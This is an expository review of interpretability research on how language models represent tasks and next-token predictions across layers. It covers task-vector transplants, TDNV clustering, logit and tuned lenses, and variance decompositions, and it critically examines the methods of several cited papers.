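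Hendel and colleagues tested seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families on 18 tasks with one-token answers, including letter and list manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. With the best choice of $L$, the procedure kept around 80 to 90 percent of the models' accuracy with the full set of examples, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the query alone.

The best layer was an intermediate one, and it was similar in LLaMA models of different sizes. This makes sense because in the first few layers, the arrow's hidden state does not yet contain enough information from the examples. After the last layer, the hidden state fully determines the output, so transplanting it would produce g, the answer to the dummy query, whatever the real query was. A useful task vector has to come from a layer in between, where the rule is available and enough layers remain to apply it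 to a new letter.

In a normal prompt, the later layers can attend to the examples, so they might not need the vector. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving LLaMA examples of one task and inserting the vector for another. When the examples showed the next-letter task and the vector was for to-uppercase, the model capitalised the query 77 percent of the time. When the examples asked for the last item in a list and the vector was for the first item, it gave the first item 78 percent of the time. When the two tasks were past tense and gerunds, it performed the inserted vector's task 95 percent of the time. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the hidden state at the arrow, at least for these pairs of tasks.

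Hendel and colleagues also applied early exit to the vectors. In LLaMA 13B, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "English" for French-to-English translation, and "alphabet" and "preceding" for the previous-letter task. None of these words appeared in the prompts. The lists also contained many unrelated tokens, such as "Mason" and "Santi", so this is weaker evidence than the transplants.

### Task clusters across the layers

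Jiang and colleagues measured how compact the tasks are at every layer. They used two groups of five tasks:

| Letter tasks | List tasks, for the list a, b, c |
|---|---|
| Copy: a → a | First item: a |
| Next letter: a → b | Last item: c |
| To uppercase: a → A | Length: 3 |
| Previous letter: b → a | First item in uppercase: A |
| Two letters on: a → c | Last item in uppercase: C |

For each task, Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 prompts with 15 examples each and recorded the hidden state of the last arrow. They then computed TDNV, the spread within tasks divided by the squared distance between task means. Their main model was Deepseek-coder-7B, and they also tested Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba.

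In all of these models, TDNV fell and then rose with depth. In Deepseek-coder, the layer with the lowest TDNV was also the best one for extracting a task vector. Early-exit accuracy stayed low up to about that layer and then climbed quickly. The list tasks, and both groups combined, gave similar curves.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the early layers extract the task from the examples and the later layers apply it to the query. They first called these stages compression and expansion. The current version of the paper, *From Compression to Expression*, calls the second stage "expression", which is less likely to suggest a rise in dimension, something TDNV doesn't measure.

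Because the minima and maxima match, researchers can use TDNV to find the best layer for a task vector from hidden states recorded in ordinary runs of the model. Hendel and colleagues had to find that layer by trying the transplant at one layer after another.

Task-vector accuracy falls after the TDNV minimum, but the model may still encode the task in these later layers. The arrow's hidden state now contains more information about the dummy query and its answer, and fewer layers remain to process the real query. Either change can make a transplant fail, even if a probe could still identify the task perfectly.

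Jiang and colleagues also traced which positions influence the prediction through attention. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight to estimate how much the weight affects the answer. In the shallow layers, the strongest links ran between the input and output of each example. In the intermediate layers, they led to the last arrow, and in the deep layers, they connected the query with the arrow. This order fits the proposed two stages. Mamba's TDNV curve has the same shape even though Mamba has no attention, so attention can't be necessary for that shape.

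The curve depends on training. In Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with public training checkpoints, TDNV was flat across the layers at random initialisation, and the U shape appeared and deepened during training. Among Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, larger ones had a lower minimum TDNV and were more accurate, both with examples and with task vectors. Compact task states may help the larger models, but size also improves many other abilities, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from compactness.

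### What the fixed query leaves open

In the letter tasks, every prompt has the same query and ends in the same arrow, so none of the variance at the last position can come from the identity of the input token. The falling curve shows that hidden states separate by task, but it can't show that the task displaces the input token, because that token never varies. Testing that claim would require varying the final token as well, for example by ending half of the prompts for each task in a colon, and comparing the shares of variance due to task and to final token.

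The fixed query also gives each task a single answer, so clusters by task are also clusters by answer. The low early-exit accuracy at the TDNV minimum suggests that the clusters don't yet reflect the answer, though early exit can miss an answer that is present in another form. The transplants are better evidence because a task vector produces correct answers to queries it has never been combined with, which a stored answer could not do.

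The rise in TDNV after the minimum is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the model incorporating the query. In the four-state example, TDNV rose partly because different queries had different answers, which spread out the states within each task. But a fixed query can't cause this spread, and the correct prompts for each task all have the same answer. The task means may instead move closer together, since the answers are all single letters and may have similar output vectors. Wrong or uncertain predictions could also spread out the states, as could details of particular examples that the later layers copy to the arrow. Plotting the spread within tasks and the distances between task means separately would show which causes the rise.

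The query may also not have been constant in every experiment. Jiang and colleagues describe average task vectors as averages over different queries as well as different examples.

Wu and Varshney (2024) did vary the last input token in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*. They trained a six-layer model from scratch on artificial tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction, which was a string of random symbols generated from a pattern, followed by a one-token input. The model had to predict a one-token output. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the last token alone didn't reveal the task.

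Wu and Varshney clustered the last hidden states with k-means and compared the clusters with the tasks. The match improved gradually over training and was generally better in higher layers. At the embedding layer, where the hidden state contains only the input token, the match hardly changed. Even instructions for different tasks that differed by only one symbol mostly fell into separate clusters. In this setting, the task gains influence over the arrangement of hidden states at the expense of the input token.

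The model's accuracy stayed near zero for the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model learned to identify tasks before it learned to solve them. However, it learned these tasks through weight updates and identified them from instructions, so the result may not apply to tasks that a model infers from examples. Wu and Varshney also found similar clusters in pretrained models such as LLaMA-7B, but there they labeled tasks only as knowledge, linguistic or translation. Differences in vocabulary could explain much of that grouping.

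### Why more examples tighten the clusters

Jiang and colleagues found that adding examples lowered TDNV at every layer. To explain this, they split the task vector for a prompt with $K$ examples into three parts:

$$h(K) = \mu(\infty) + \big[\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)\big] + \big[h(K) - \mu(K)\big]$$

Here $\mu(K)$ is the average vector over many prompts for the same task, and $\mu(\infty)$ is its limit as the number of examples grows. The first bracket is the bias, the difference between the average vector and this limit. The second is the deviation of one prompt's vector from the average, and its mean squared length is the variance.

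They then analysed a single attention layer in which each example is one vector. A version with a fixed query shows the argument most simply. Suppose that the query contributes a constant vector $q$, and that example $i$ contributes a random vector $a_i$ with mean $m$ and total variance $V$. The examples are independent, and attention averages all the contributions:

$$h(K) = \frac{q + a_1 + \dots + a_K}{K+1}$$

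The effect of more examples follows in a few steps:

1. With no examples, the result is $q$ for every task. The tasks are indistinguishable.
2. With $K$ examples, the mean result is $(q + Km)/(K+1)$. Its distance from $m$ is $\lVert q - m \rVert/(K+1)$, so the bias shrinks.
3. The random differences between examples partly cancel in the average. The variance is $KV/(K+1)^2$, which is close to $V/K$ when $K$ is large.
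4. For two tasks with the same query and example means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the average results differ by $K(m_1 - m_2)/(K+1)$.
5. Dividing the average variance by the squared distance gives

$$\frac{V_1 + V_2}{2K\,\lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2}$$

The factor $K+1$ cancels, and so does $q$. Each pair's contribution to TDNV is therefore inversely proportional to the number of examples:

| Examples | Remaining bias | Variance within a task | TDNV compared with one example |
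|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 V | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.14 V | 20% |
| 15 | 6% | 0.06 V | 7% |

The fall in bias does not affect TDNV in this model. The constant query pulls every task towards the same point, which reduces the spread within each task and the distances between tasks by the same factor. The clusters become tighter relative to their separation only because the differences between examples average out.

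In Deepseek-coder, bias and variance at the most compressed layer both fell roughly in proportion to $1/K$. Injecting the average of many task vectors also worked better than injecting an individual one, as we would expect if the differences within a task were mostly noise. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. Convergence with more examples would also be consistent with the task vector representing a belief about which task the prompt contains.

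The argument holds only if the examples are independent. Repeating each of five examples three times doesn't change their average or cancel any more of their differences. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction by extending prompts with either repeated or new examples. New examples raised accuracy and lowered TDNV, while repeated ones left both largely unchanged.

Averaging can't be the whole mechanism, however, because the examples for "next letter" and "previous letter" contain almost the same letters, and an average of the letter embeddings would barely distinguish the two tasks. The model first has to relate the input and output within each example. The links that Jiang and colleagues found in the shallow layers may reflect this step. The averaging argument also concerns the number of examples at one layer, so it doesn't explain why TDNV changes with depth.

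### Wrong examples and their position

Models often perform well even when some examples are wrong. Jiang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the examples with incorrect pairs. Accuracy changed little until about 40 percent of the examples were incorrect, then dropped quickly. TDNV rose at all layers as the share increased, and when every example was wrong, the U shape disappeared.

The averaging model predicts much of this. If a share $\rho$ of the examples are wrong, and wrong examples contribute the same mean vector whatever the task, the distance between two task means is multiplied by $1 - \rho$. When 40 percent of the examples are wrong, the squared distance falls to 36 percent of its original value, so TDNV would be about 2.8 times as high if the spread stayed the same. The tasks could still be far enough apart for the later layers to distinguish. When all the examples are wrong,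 the task means are identical.

Jiang and colleagues report that the minimum TDNV stayed below 1 as long as less than 40 percent of the examples were wrong, which they interpret as the variance still being smaller than the distance between tasks. But with five tasks, a total of 1 averages only 0.05 per ordered pair, so the tasks are still very well separated at that value. A TDNV of 1 is therefore not a natural boundary between distinct and overlapping tasks, and the match with the drop in accuracy may be a coincidence.

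A wrong example late in the prompt raised TDNV at the last arrow, and lowered accuracy, more than an early one did. Jiang and colleagues also measured TDNV at the arrow in each example, and found that an error raised it most in the next example. The effect faded as correct examples followed.

Equal averaging explains why an error's effect fades, because each new example reduces the error's weight. But it would give early and late errors the same weight at the last arrow. The model must therefore favour recent examples, either by attending to them more or by using earlier examples to interpret later ones.

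### Subjects in early layers and answers in late ones

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared giving a model examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. For every question, the task is to output the letter of the correct option, from A to D. They recorded the hidden state of the last token in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models.

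At each layer, they looked for regions where hidden states were densely packed and merged any that were not statistically distinct. They compared the resulting clusters with the subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. Without examples in the prompt, the index stayed below 0.27 in Llama 3 8B. With five examples, it reached 0.82 in that model, 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral. The clusters matched the subjects best very early, around layer 3 or 4 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of that model, more than 80 percent of the hidden states came from a single subject.

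With examples in the prompt, the number of clusters in Llama 3 8B fell sharply near layer 17, from 60–70 to 10–20. Intrinsic dimension peaked just before this drop.

Fine-tuning had a different effect. Doimo and colleagues trained the models until they were about as accurate without examples as the original models were with five. The early layers of the fine-tuned models grouped the questions by subject much less clearly, but their late layers formed sharper clusters for the answers A, B, C and D. Since the two methods gave similar accuracy, good performance on these questions requires neither the clear grouping by subject nor the sharper answer clusters.

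These results group prompts by subject, whereas Jiang and colleagues grouped them by task. A subject such as biology describes what a question is about, but the model has to apply the same rule in all 57 subjects. This may be why the subject clusters peak within the first few layers, while the clusters for letter and list tasks peak around the middle.

Shared text may also account for part of the effect of examples. Doimo and colleagues drew the examples from a set with only five per subject. If all five examples in a prompt come from the question's subject, every question on that subject follows the same examples, possibly in a different order. The prompts would then share much of their wording, and attention could give them similar hidden states even if the model had identified nothing about the subject. The early peak fits this explanation. Testing prompts with examples from other subjects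 would show how much of the grouping remains without the shared text.

### Task vectors just before the answer

Hendel and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues studied task vectors mainly at the last position in the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines other positions in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Each example in its prompts is a question and an answer, marked by "Q:" and "A:" for every task.

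At each marker, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, and tested whether the marker's hidden state could transfer the task to a prompt without examples. The probes were almost perfect at all the markers once the model had seen one complete example. Probe accuracy remained high for a smaller set of tasks with shared vocabulary, so differences in wording don't explain the whole result. However, transfer worked almost exclusively at the colon just before the answer. At the other markers, it restored almost no accuracy on most tasks.

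A model can therefore hold decodable task information throughout the prompt but form a transferable task vector only when it is about to answer. Li and colleagues call these vectors "just-in-time" representations. A vector appears at the colon before an answer, is absent at the next few markers, and reappears before the following answer, usually in a more effective form.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because a transplant at the last colon acts directly on the prediction, while a transplant at the "Q" can help only if the last colon attends to it and copies the right content in the remaining layers. Li and colleagues also moved hidden states between different types of marker. Inserting states from the colon after "Q" at the colon before the answer partly restored the task, so some of the usable information was already present at the earlier position, although the standard test had not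 detected it there.

Some tasks also lacked an effective vector at the last colon. On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy. The exceptions were two tasks that involved counting how many of three words were colours or fruits. The Gemma models improved at these tasks with more examples, but even with 32 examples, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results that a single vector doesn't capture. Jiang and colleagues' list tasks include finding a list's length, but a curve for the whole group can't show whether that task transfers as well as the others.

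When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, such as an antonym for one word and something else for the next, the vector at the colon typically supported only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas just before their answers. But inserting the vectors at the commas alone didn't fully restore those operations, so the information is probably spread over several positions. The vector at the colon often remained effective for longer when the task was to repeat one operation or manipulate a whole list.

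The hidden states for the antonym task also formed different clusters depending on whether the task stood alone or came first in a series, although both led to the same answers. Distinct clusters can therefore reflect what comes later in the answer or other features of the prompt, rather than different rules.

In the Gemma models, the spread of the task vectors generally decreased as the number of examples grew, as the averaging argument predicts. In some of the Qwen3 models, both the spread and the length of the vectors increased, so these results may be compatible with tighter clusters. Computing TDNV on the same vectors would settle the question, because TDNV doesn't depend on overall scale.

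Li and colleagues mostly moved one hidden state at one layer, which limits what a failed transfer can show. A task might depend on several positions together, or on information that the model forms at different layers. Overwriting a hidden state may also erase something later layers need. Li and colleagues checked this last possibility with function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of several attention heads and add to a hidden state instead of replacing it. The counting tasks were still hard to transfer.

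## How late layers reorganise around the next token

The unembedding matrix is the same for every prompt. After the final normalisation, it gives vocabulary item $v$ the score $w_v \cdot h$, where $w_v$ is that item's row of the matrix and $h$ is the hidden state. The last layer's output therefore has to score higher on the predicted token's row than on any other row, whereas a middle layer can represent the likely next token along any direction that a later layer can decode.

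The model's preference between two tokens $a$ and $b$ depends only on $(w_a - w_b) \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. The final states of all prompts where $a$ is a better next token than $b$ therefore have to lie on the same side of one fixed boundary, whatever their input tokens and tasks. The matrix also has far more rows than a hidden state has entries, so almost every direction in the final state affects some tokens' scores. If traces of the input token remain, they shift probability between tokens, and training discourages the shifts that hurt the prediction. These constraints explain why the arrangement of hidden states has to change before the output, but not how early or how abruptly.

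### Four stages and a deletion test

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
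| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Researchers identified these stages partly by damaging models. They deleted one layer at a time, passing the hidden state unchanged to the next layer, or swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, GPT-2 and Pythia models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy. The first layer was an exception, and deleting it made the models' predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

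This tolerance is consistent with a running sum that changes in small steps, but the test only separates the ends of the network from the middle. The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages, at about half depth, comes largely from the logit lens, which can miss a prediction encoded in another form. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy.

### Steering the input or the answer

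In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for this change by intervening on hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is". Combining 12 intervals with 12 starting months gives 144 prompts, and each answer is correct for 12 of them, one per starting month. The task therefore separates the answer from the input, unlike the letter tasks with a fixed query.

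At each layer, they tried two kinds of change:

- **Input:** at the position of the starting month, they added the difference between the mean hidden states for two starting months.
- **Answer:** at the last position, they added the difference between the mean hidden states for two predicted months.

Haim and McNamee then measured how far each change shifted the model's preference from the old answer to the new one. Input changes were effective in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and answer changes in the last third. Changing the interval instead of the month gave the same early pattern. They interpret this as a sharp transition from processing the context to forming a prediction.

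Part of the pattern would appear in any model that solves the task. Once the last position has copied what it needs from the starting month, changing the month's hidden state can no longer affect the answer. Since every prompt ends in the same word, the mean states for different answers are almost identical in the first layers, so the answer change adds almost nothing there. The handover comes at a similar relative depth in all three models, which is more informative. After that point, a single direction shifts the answer across prompts with different months and intervals, which suggests that the models represent the same answer in a common form across these prompts.

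The arrangement of hidden states changed less abruptly in ordinary text. Haim and McNamee took sets of 1,000 Wikipedia sequences that all ended in a full stop. At each layer, they compared the distance between two sequences' hidden states with the difference between the model's final predictions at those positions. At the full stop, where the input token was always the same, the correlation between the two rose gradually with depth.

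Three positions earlier, where the input tokens differed, the angle between two states was unrelated to the predictions in the early layers but correlated with them in the late ones. We would expect this if differences between input tokens dominate the angles at first and lose influence later. Euclidean distance showed no stable relation to the predictions at any depth. When the words were in random order, the angles showed no consistent relation to the predictions.

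### Direction and length

Haim and McNamee also tested direction and length separately in the months task. To change only the direction, they replaced a state's direction with the average direction for another month and kept the state's length. This changed the answer when they did it at the last position in the late layers. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer or position.

They conclude that late layers encode the prediction in the direction of the hidden state, while its length carries information about the context that doesn't determine the prediction. But the architecture explains much of the result for length. These models normalise the input to every block and to the unembedding matrix, so rescaling a state only affects how easily later additions can change its direction.

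Changing the direction at the starting month had no effect, even in early layers, which is harder to explain. Directly after the embedding, giving March the direction of May should have almost the same effect as writing "May" in the prompt, because the first block normalises both vectors to the same length. Haim and McNamee expected this result because they think direction matters mainly in the late phase, but they don't explain how the result fits with normalisation. Without that explanation, the experiment is weak evidence that direction matters less in early layers.

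### Tracking where the prediction can be read

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used the tuned lens to follow next-token information through eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, the lens corrects the hidden state before applying the usual output map:

$$\tilde h = (I + A)h + b, \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(\tilde h)$$

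$A$ is a learned matrix, $b$ a learned offset and $I$ the identity matrix. If $A$ and $b$ are zero, the result is the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues found the input directions that $A$ changes most and called the span of these directions the predictive readout subspace. They then measured the angles between the subspaces of neighbouring layers. If the average cosine of these angles is 1, the two subspaces are identical.

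In all eight models, this similarity rose, levelled off and then fell, which they used to divide the network into three phases:

| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Similarity between neighbouring layers | Rises | Nearly flat | Falls |
| Trained lens finds the model's final choice | 20–35% of positions | Up to about 56% | More often still |
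| Logit lens finds it | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

In the last phase, the vectors that the layers add become up to ten times as long and, in seven of the eight models, concentrate on fewer directions. The last phase spans a similar number of layers regardless of model depth, while the middle phase is longer in deeper models. Lombardo and colleagues propose that the first phase creates a set of candidates, the middle phase selects one, and the last phase represents it in a form that the unembedding matrix can use.

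The gap between the two lenses is good evidence for the last step. A trained linear map can recover predictions well before the end, but the fixed output map can recover them only in the last layers. The evidence for an early set of candidates is weaker. A trained lens at the first layer can predict the next token from common pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", as a transformer with no layers does, so its successes don't show that the model has started to choose between candidates. Training another lens on the embeddings would show how many of these successes the current token explains.

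The subspace also may not contain all the next-token information. $A$ is only a correction, so it can leave out a direction that already has the form the unembedding matrix requires. Less correction is needed near the output, so $A$ should become small there. The similarity score doesn't depend on the size of $A$, so accidental directions left over from training could then make neighbouring subspaces look different. Training two lenses on the same layer with different data would show how much of the late fall in similarity comes from these directions.

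The method also partly determines the number of phases. Lombardo and colleagues look for one boundary in each half of the network, so any curve with a single smooth hump would give three phases. They didn't intervene on the subspaces, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

The boundaries in these studies lie at about half, two thirds and four fifths of the network's depth. They don't have to coincide, because the logit lens's predictions can begin to approach the final one before the answer has a direction strong enough to steer the output, and more layers may pass before the unembedding matrix ranks the right token first. The studies also used different models, so the order of these changes isn't certain.

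### An apparent loss of information before the output

In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) report that information about the next token peaks in the upper-middle layers and then falls. If so, the last layers would discard some of this information while preparing the model's output.

Their method, InfoRidge, takes the hidden states $z_i$ at the last position of about 100 prompts and the embeddings $y_i$ of the correct next tokens, all scaled to length 1. For $n$ prompts, it builds a similarity matrix with entries

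$$(G_Z)_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2/2}$$

and another, $G_Y$, from the embeddings in the same way. It then combines three matrix entropies:

$$\hat I = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) - H(G_{ZY})$$

$G_{ZY}$ is the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices, rescaled so that its eigenvalues sum to 1. The estimate is high when prompts with similar hidden states also have similar next tokens.

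Chang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on tasks such as working out family relations. They also trained GPT-2 Small to continue number sequences that go up by a fixed step and wrap around at 13, with a random number attached to each term. The model saw nine terms and had to predict the tenth. They tested it by early exit on the same kind of sequence and on sequences that wrap around at other numbers from 5 to 25:

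| Layer (of 12) | Estimated information | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 | Accuracy, other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The estimate is almost zero at the last layer, where the model is most accurate on the sequences it trained on. The true mutual information there must be much higher. If the 13 answers are equally common, the uncertainty about which one is correct is $\ln 13 = 2.56$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By Fano's inequality, which relates errors to uncertainty, a predictor with 93.2 percent accuracy leaves at most 0.42 nats of that uncertainty. The last hidden state must therefore contain at least 2.1 nats of information about the answer, more than 100 times the estimate.

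The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also implies that neither the rise nor the fall in the estimate reflects a change in the amount of information. If the hidden state at every layer determines the prompt, its true mutual information with the next token is the same at every layer.

A direction that all the hidden states share could produce the fall. Suppose there are two equally common answers with embeddings at right angles, and all prompts with the same answer have the same hidden state. The hidden state then identifies the answer perfectly, and the true information is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. But the estimate depends on the cosine similarity between the two groups of hidden states:

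| Cosine similarity between the groups | Estimated information |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 |

The two middle values are the similarities between unrelated tokens we calculated earlier for the middle and end of GPT-2. A growing common vector can therefore sharply lower the estimate even while the answers remain perfectly distinguishable. Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other similarity functions, but both also use vectors whose mean has not been subtracted. Repeating the estimate on centred vectors, or training a probe at each layer, would be a better check.

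Chang and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where the model holds its most general knowledge, before the last layers memorise the training patterns. The fall in accuracy on other sequences, from 56.9 to 50.0 percent, seems to support this, but the model can complete many of those sequences by copying from the prompt. A sequence that wraps around at 7 repeats after seven terms, so its tenth term already appears in the prompt. If the wrap-around numbers and steps are equally common, this happens in about 49 percent of the other sequences. It never happens when the sequence wraps around at 13. Copying, unlike a general understanding of the rule, would explain why layer 8 gets 35 percent of the unfamiliar sequences right but almost none of the familiar ones.

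A separate intervention gives better evidence that the last layers specialise. Chang and colleagues took a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned on sequences that wrap around at 13, froze its weights, and learned only a multiplier for what each layer adds. Training the multipliers on the other sequences raised accuracy on those from 39 to 65 percent but lowered it on the fine-tuning sequences from 100 to 72 percent. It also gave the last layer less weight than training on the fine-tuning sequences did. The last layers therefore seem to favour the rule the model was fine-tuned on, which they could do without losing information about the answer.

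### Information that the output map doesn't express

A hidden state can also contain an answer that the unembedding matrix fails to express. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this at the last layer over the course of training. The unembedding matrix is fixed in a finished model, but during training it changes along with the hidden states. If the hidden state changes from $h$ to $h'$ between two checkpoints, and a token's row from $w$ to $w'$, the token's score changes by

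$$h' \cdot w' - h \cdot w = (h' - h) \cdot w + h' \cdot (w' - w)$$

The first term is zero if only the matrix changes, and the second is zero if only the hidden state changes. A better prediction can therefore come from a change in the hidden state, the matrix or both.

He and colleagues compared a linear probe on the final hidden state with the model's own choice between two answers. For example, after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to prefer "are" to "is". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe could identify whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by training step 512, when the model's choices were still at chance. The probe learns whichever direction separates singular from plural, but the model's choice depends only on the difference between the unembedding rows for "are" and "is", which may not yet align with that direction.

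They also decoded hidden states from one checkpoint with the unembedding matrix from another. Even the best matrix from another intermediate checkpoint left the step-512 choices at chance. For general next-token prediction in Pythia-1B, however, using the matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss on hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats, so the matrix lagged behind the hidden states at this stage.

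Applying the fully trained matrix to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 also raised verb-choice accuracy from 80.0 to 92.5 percent. When He and colleagues rotated the trained matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. Rotation preserves the angles between rows, so the improvement must have depended on the directions of the trained rows and not only on the angles between them.

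In the Pythia models, the unembedding matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. To test what controls the timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed in how fast the matrix learned. A matrix that learned faster developed earlier and closed the gap with the probe sooner, but this had little effect on the final loss. They ran each setting only once, and the matrix makes up about 42 percent of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B.

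The gap is largest early in training. Later, the matrix from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one usually decodes each hidden state best, and the model's choices catch up with the probe on several tasks. The output map is therefore a better guide to the state's contents at the last layer of a finished model than in the middle of the network or at the start of training.

### How much variance the next token accounts for

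Abrahao measured how strongly hidden states near the end of the network group by next token. In these results, "token identity" means the identity of the next token, not the one the model has just read. All the main measurements come from layer $L-1$, one layer before the last, so they don't show how the grouping changes with depth.

The study covers 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Abrahao ran them on Wikipedia text and grouped the hidden states by the token that actually came next, then used k-means to sort these groups into ten broader categories. Let token $c$ occur $n_c$ times, with mean hidden state $\mu_c$ and internal variance $\sigma_c^2$. Let category $k$ have $N_k$ occurrences and mean $m_k$, and let $\mu$ be the overall mean. The total variance, multiplied by the number of states, is

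$$\sum_c n_c \sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c \lVert \mu_c - m_{k(c)} \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k \lVert m_k - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $k(c)$ is the category of token $c$. The first term is the spread among states with the same next token, the second is the spread between tokens in a category, and the third is the spread between categories. These are the shares in five of the models:

| Model | Same next token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories |
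|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

In 13 of the 14 models, 79 to 91 percent of the variance lies among states with the same next token. Another 4 to 13 percent lies between tokens in the same category, and about 4 to 12 percent lies between categories. The exception is GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao calls degenerate because its group means lie almost on one line. The shares show no consistent trend with model size, and they changed little when the number of tokens covered rose from about 500 to about 25,000.

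The next token accounts for little variance even this close to the output because text usually allows several continuations, and the model has to represent a probability for each. If "the" comes next at two positions, but the model gave it a high probability at one and a low probability at the other, the hidden states at those positions should differ. Haim and McNamee compared hidden states with the whole predicted distribution, which better matches what the last layers have to represent than the single token that followed.

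Decoding can also be good when the share of the variance is small, as the noisy version of the four-state example showed. Abrahao describes the spread among states with the same next token as stored context, but the decomposition doesn't show that the model uses all of it. With only one layer left, other positions can copy from these states only once more.

### Why a category can't shrink to a point

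Abrahao argues that a category of next tokens can't undergo the neural collapse seen in image classifiers if the model uses context to choose between tokens in that category. If the category did collapse, the unembedding matrix would receive the same state in every context, so each token's odds would not change with context.

The argument becomes a proof for a category with two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Let $q$ be the probability of $a$ given that the next token is one of the two, and let $\bar q$ be its average. Let $I$ be the information that the hidden state gives about the choice, in nats. Let $u = w_a - w_b$, and let $R$ be an upper limit on its length. The proof has three steps:

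1. If the hidden state is informative, $q$ has to vary: $\text{Var}(q) \geq \bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$.
2. Probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the score difference $u \cdot h$, so $\text{Var}(u \cdot h) \geq 16\,\text{Var}(q)$.
3. The variance along $u$ is at most $R^2$ times the total variance $D$ of the hidden states in the category.

Together, they give

$$D \;\geq\; \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

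Suppose the context makes "is" 90 percent likely in half of cases and 10 percent likely in the other half. The hidden state then provides 0.37 nats of information, and the variance of the score difference must be at least 1.47. The actual variance is 4.83, because the score difference is $\ln 9$ in the first half of cases and $-\ln 9$ in the second half.

This minimum doesn't explain why so much variance lies among states with the same next token, because the proof requires spread within the category but doesn't determine where that spread occurs. If every context made the choice certain, all states followed by "is" could be at one point and all states followed by "are" at another, as long as the points were far enough apart. Abrahao offers only a conjecture for larger categories, and expects the minimum for 500 tokens to be at least 10,000 times weaker than for two.

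In four models, Abrahao estimated how much information the context gives about which token is chosen within each category. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, categories with more of this information also had more widely spread token means. With the finest k-means grouping, the correlation was 0.755 after controlling for the category's frequency, its number of tokens and how varied they are. Total variance within the category showed no consistent relation to this information. The information is therefore related to the 4 to 13 percent of the variance that lies between tokens, not to the much larger remainder.

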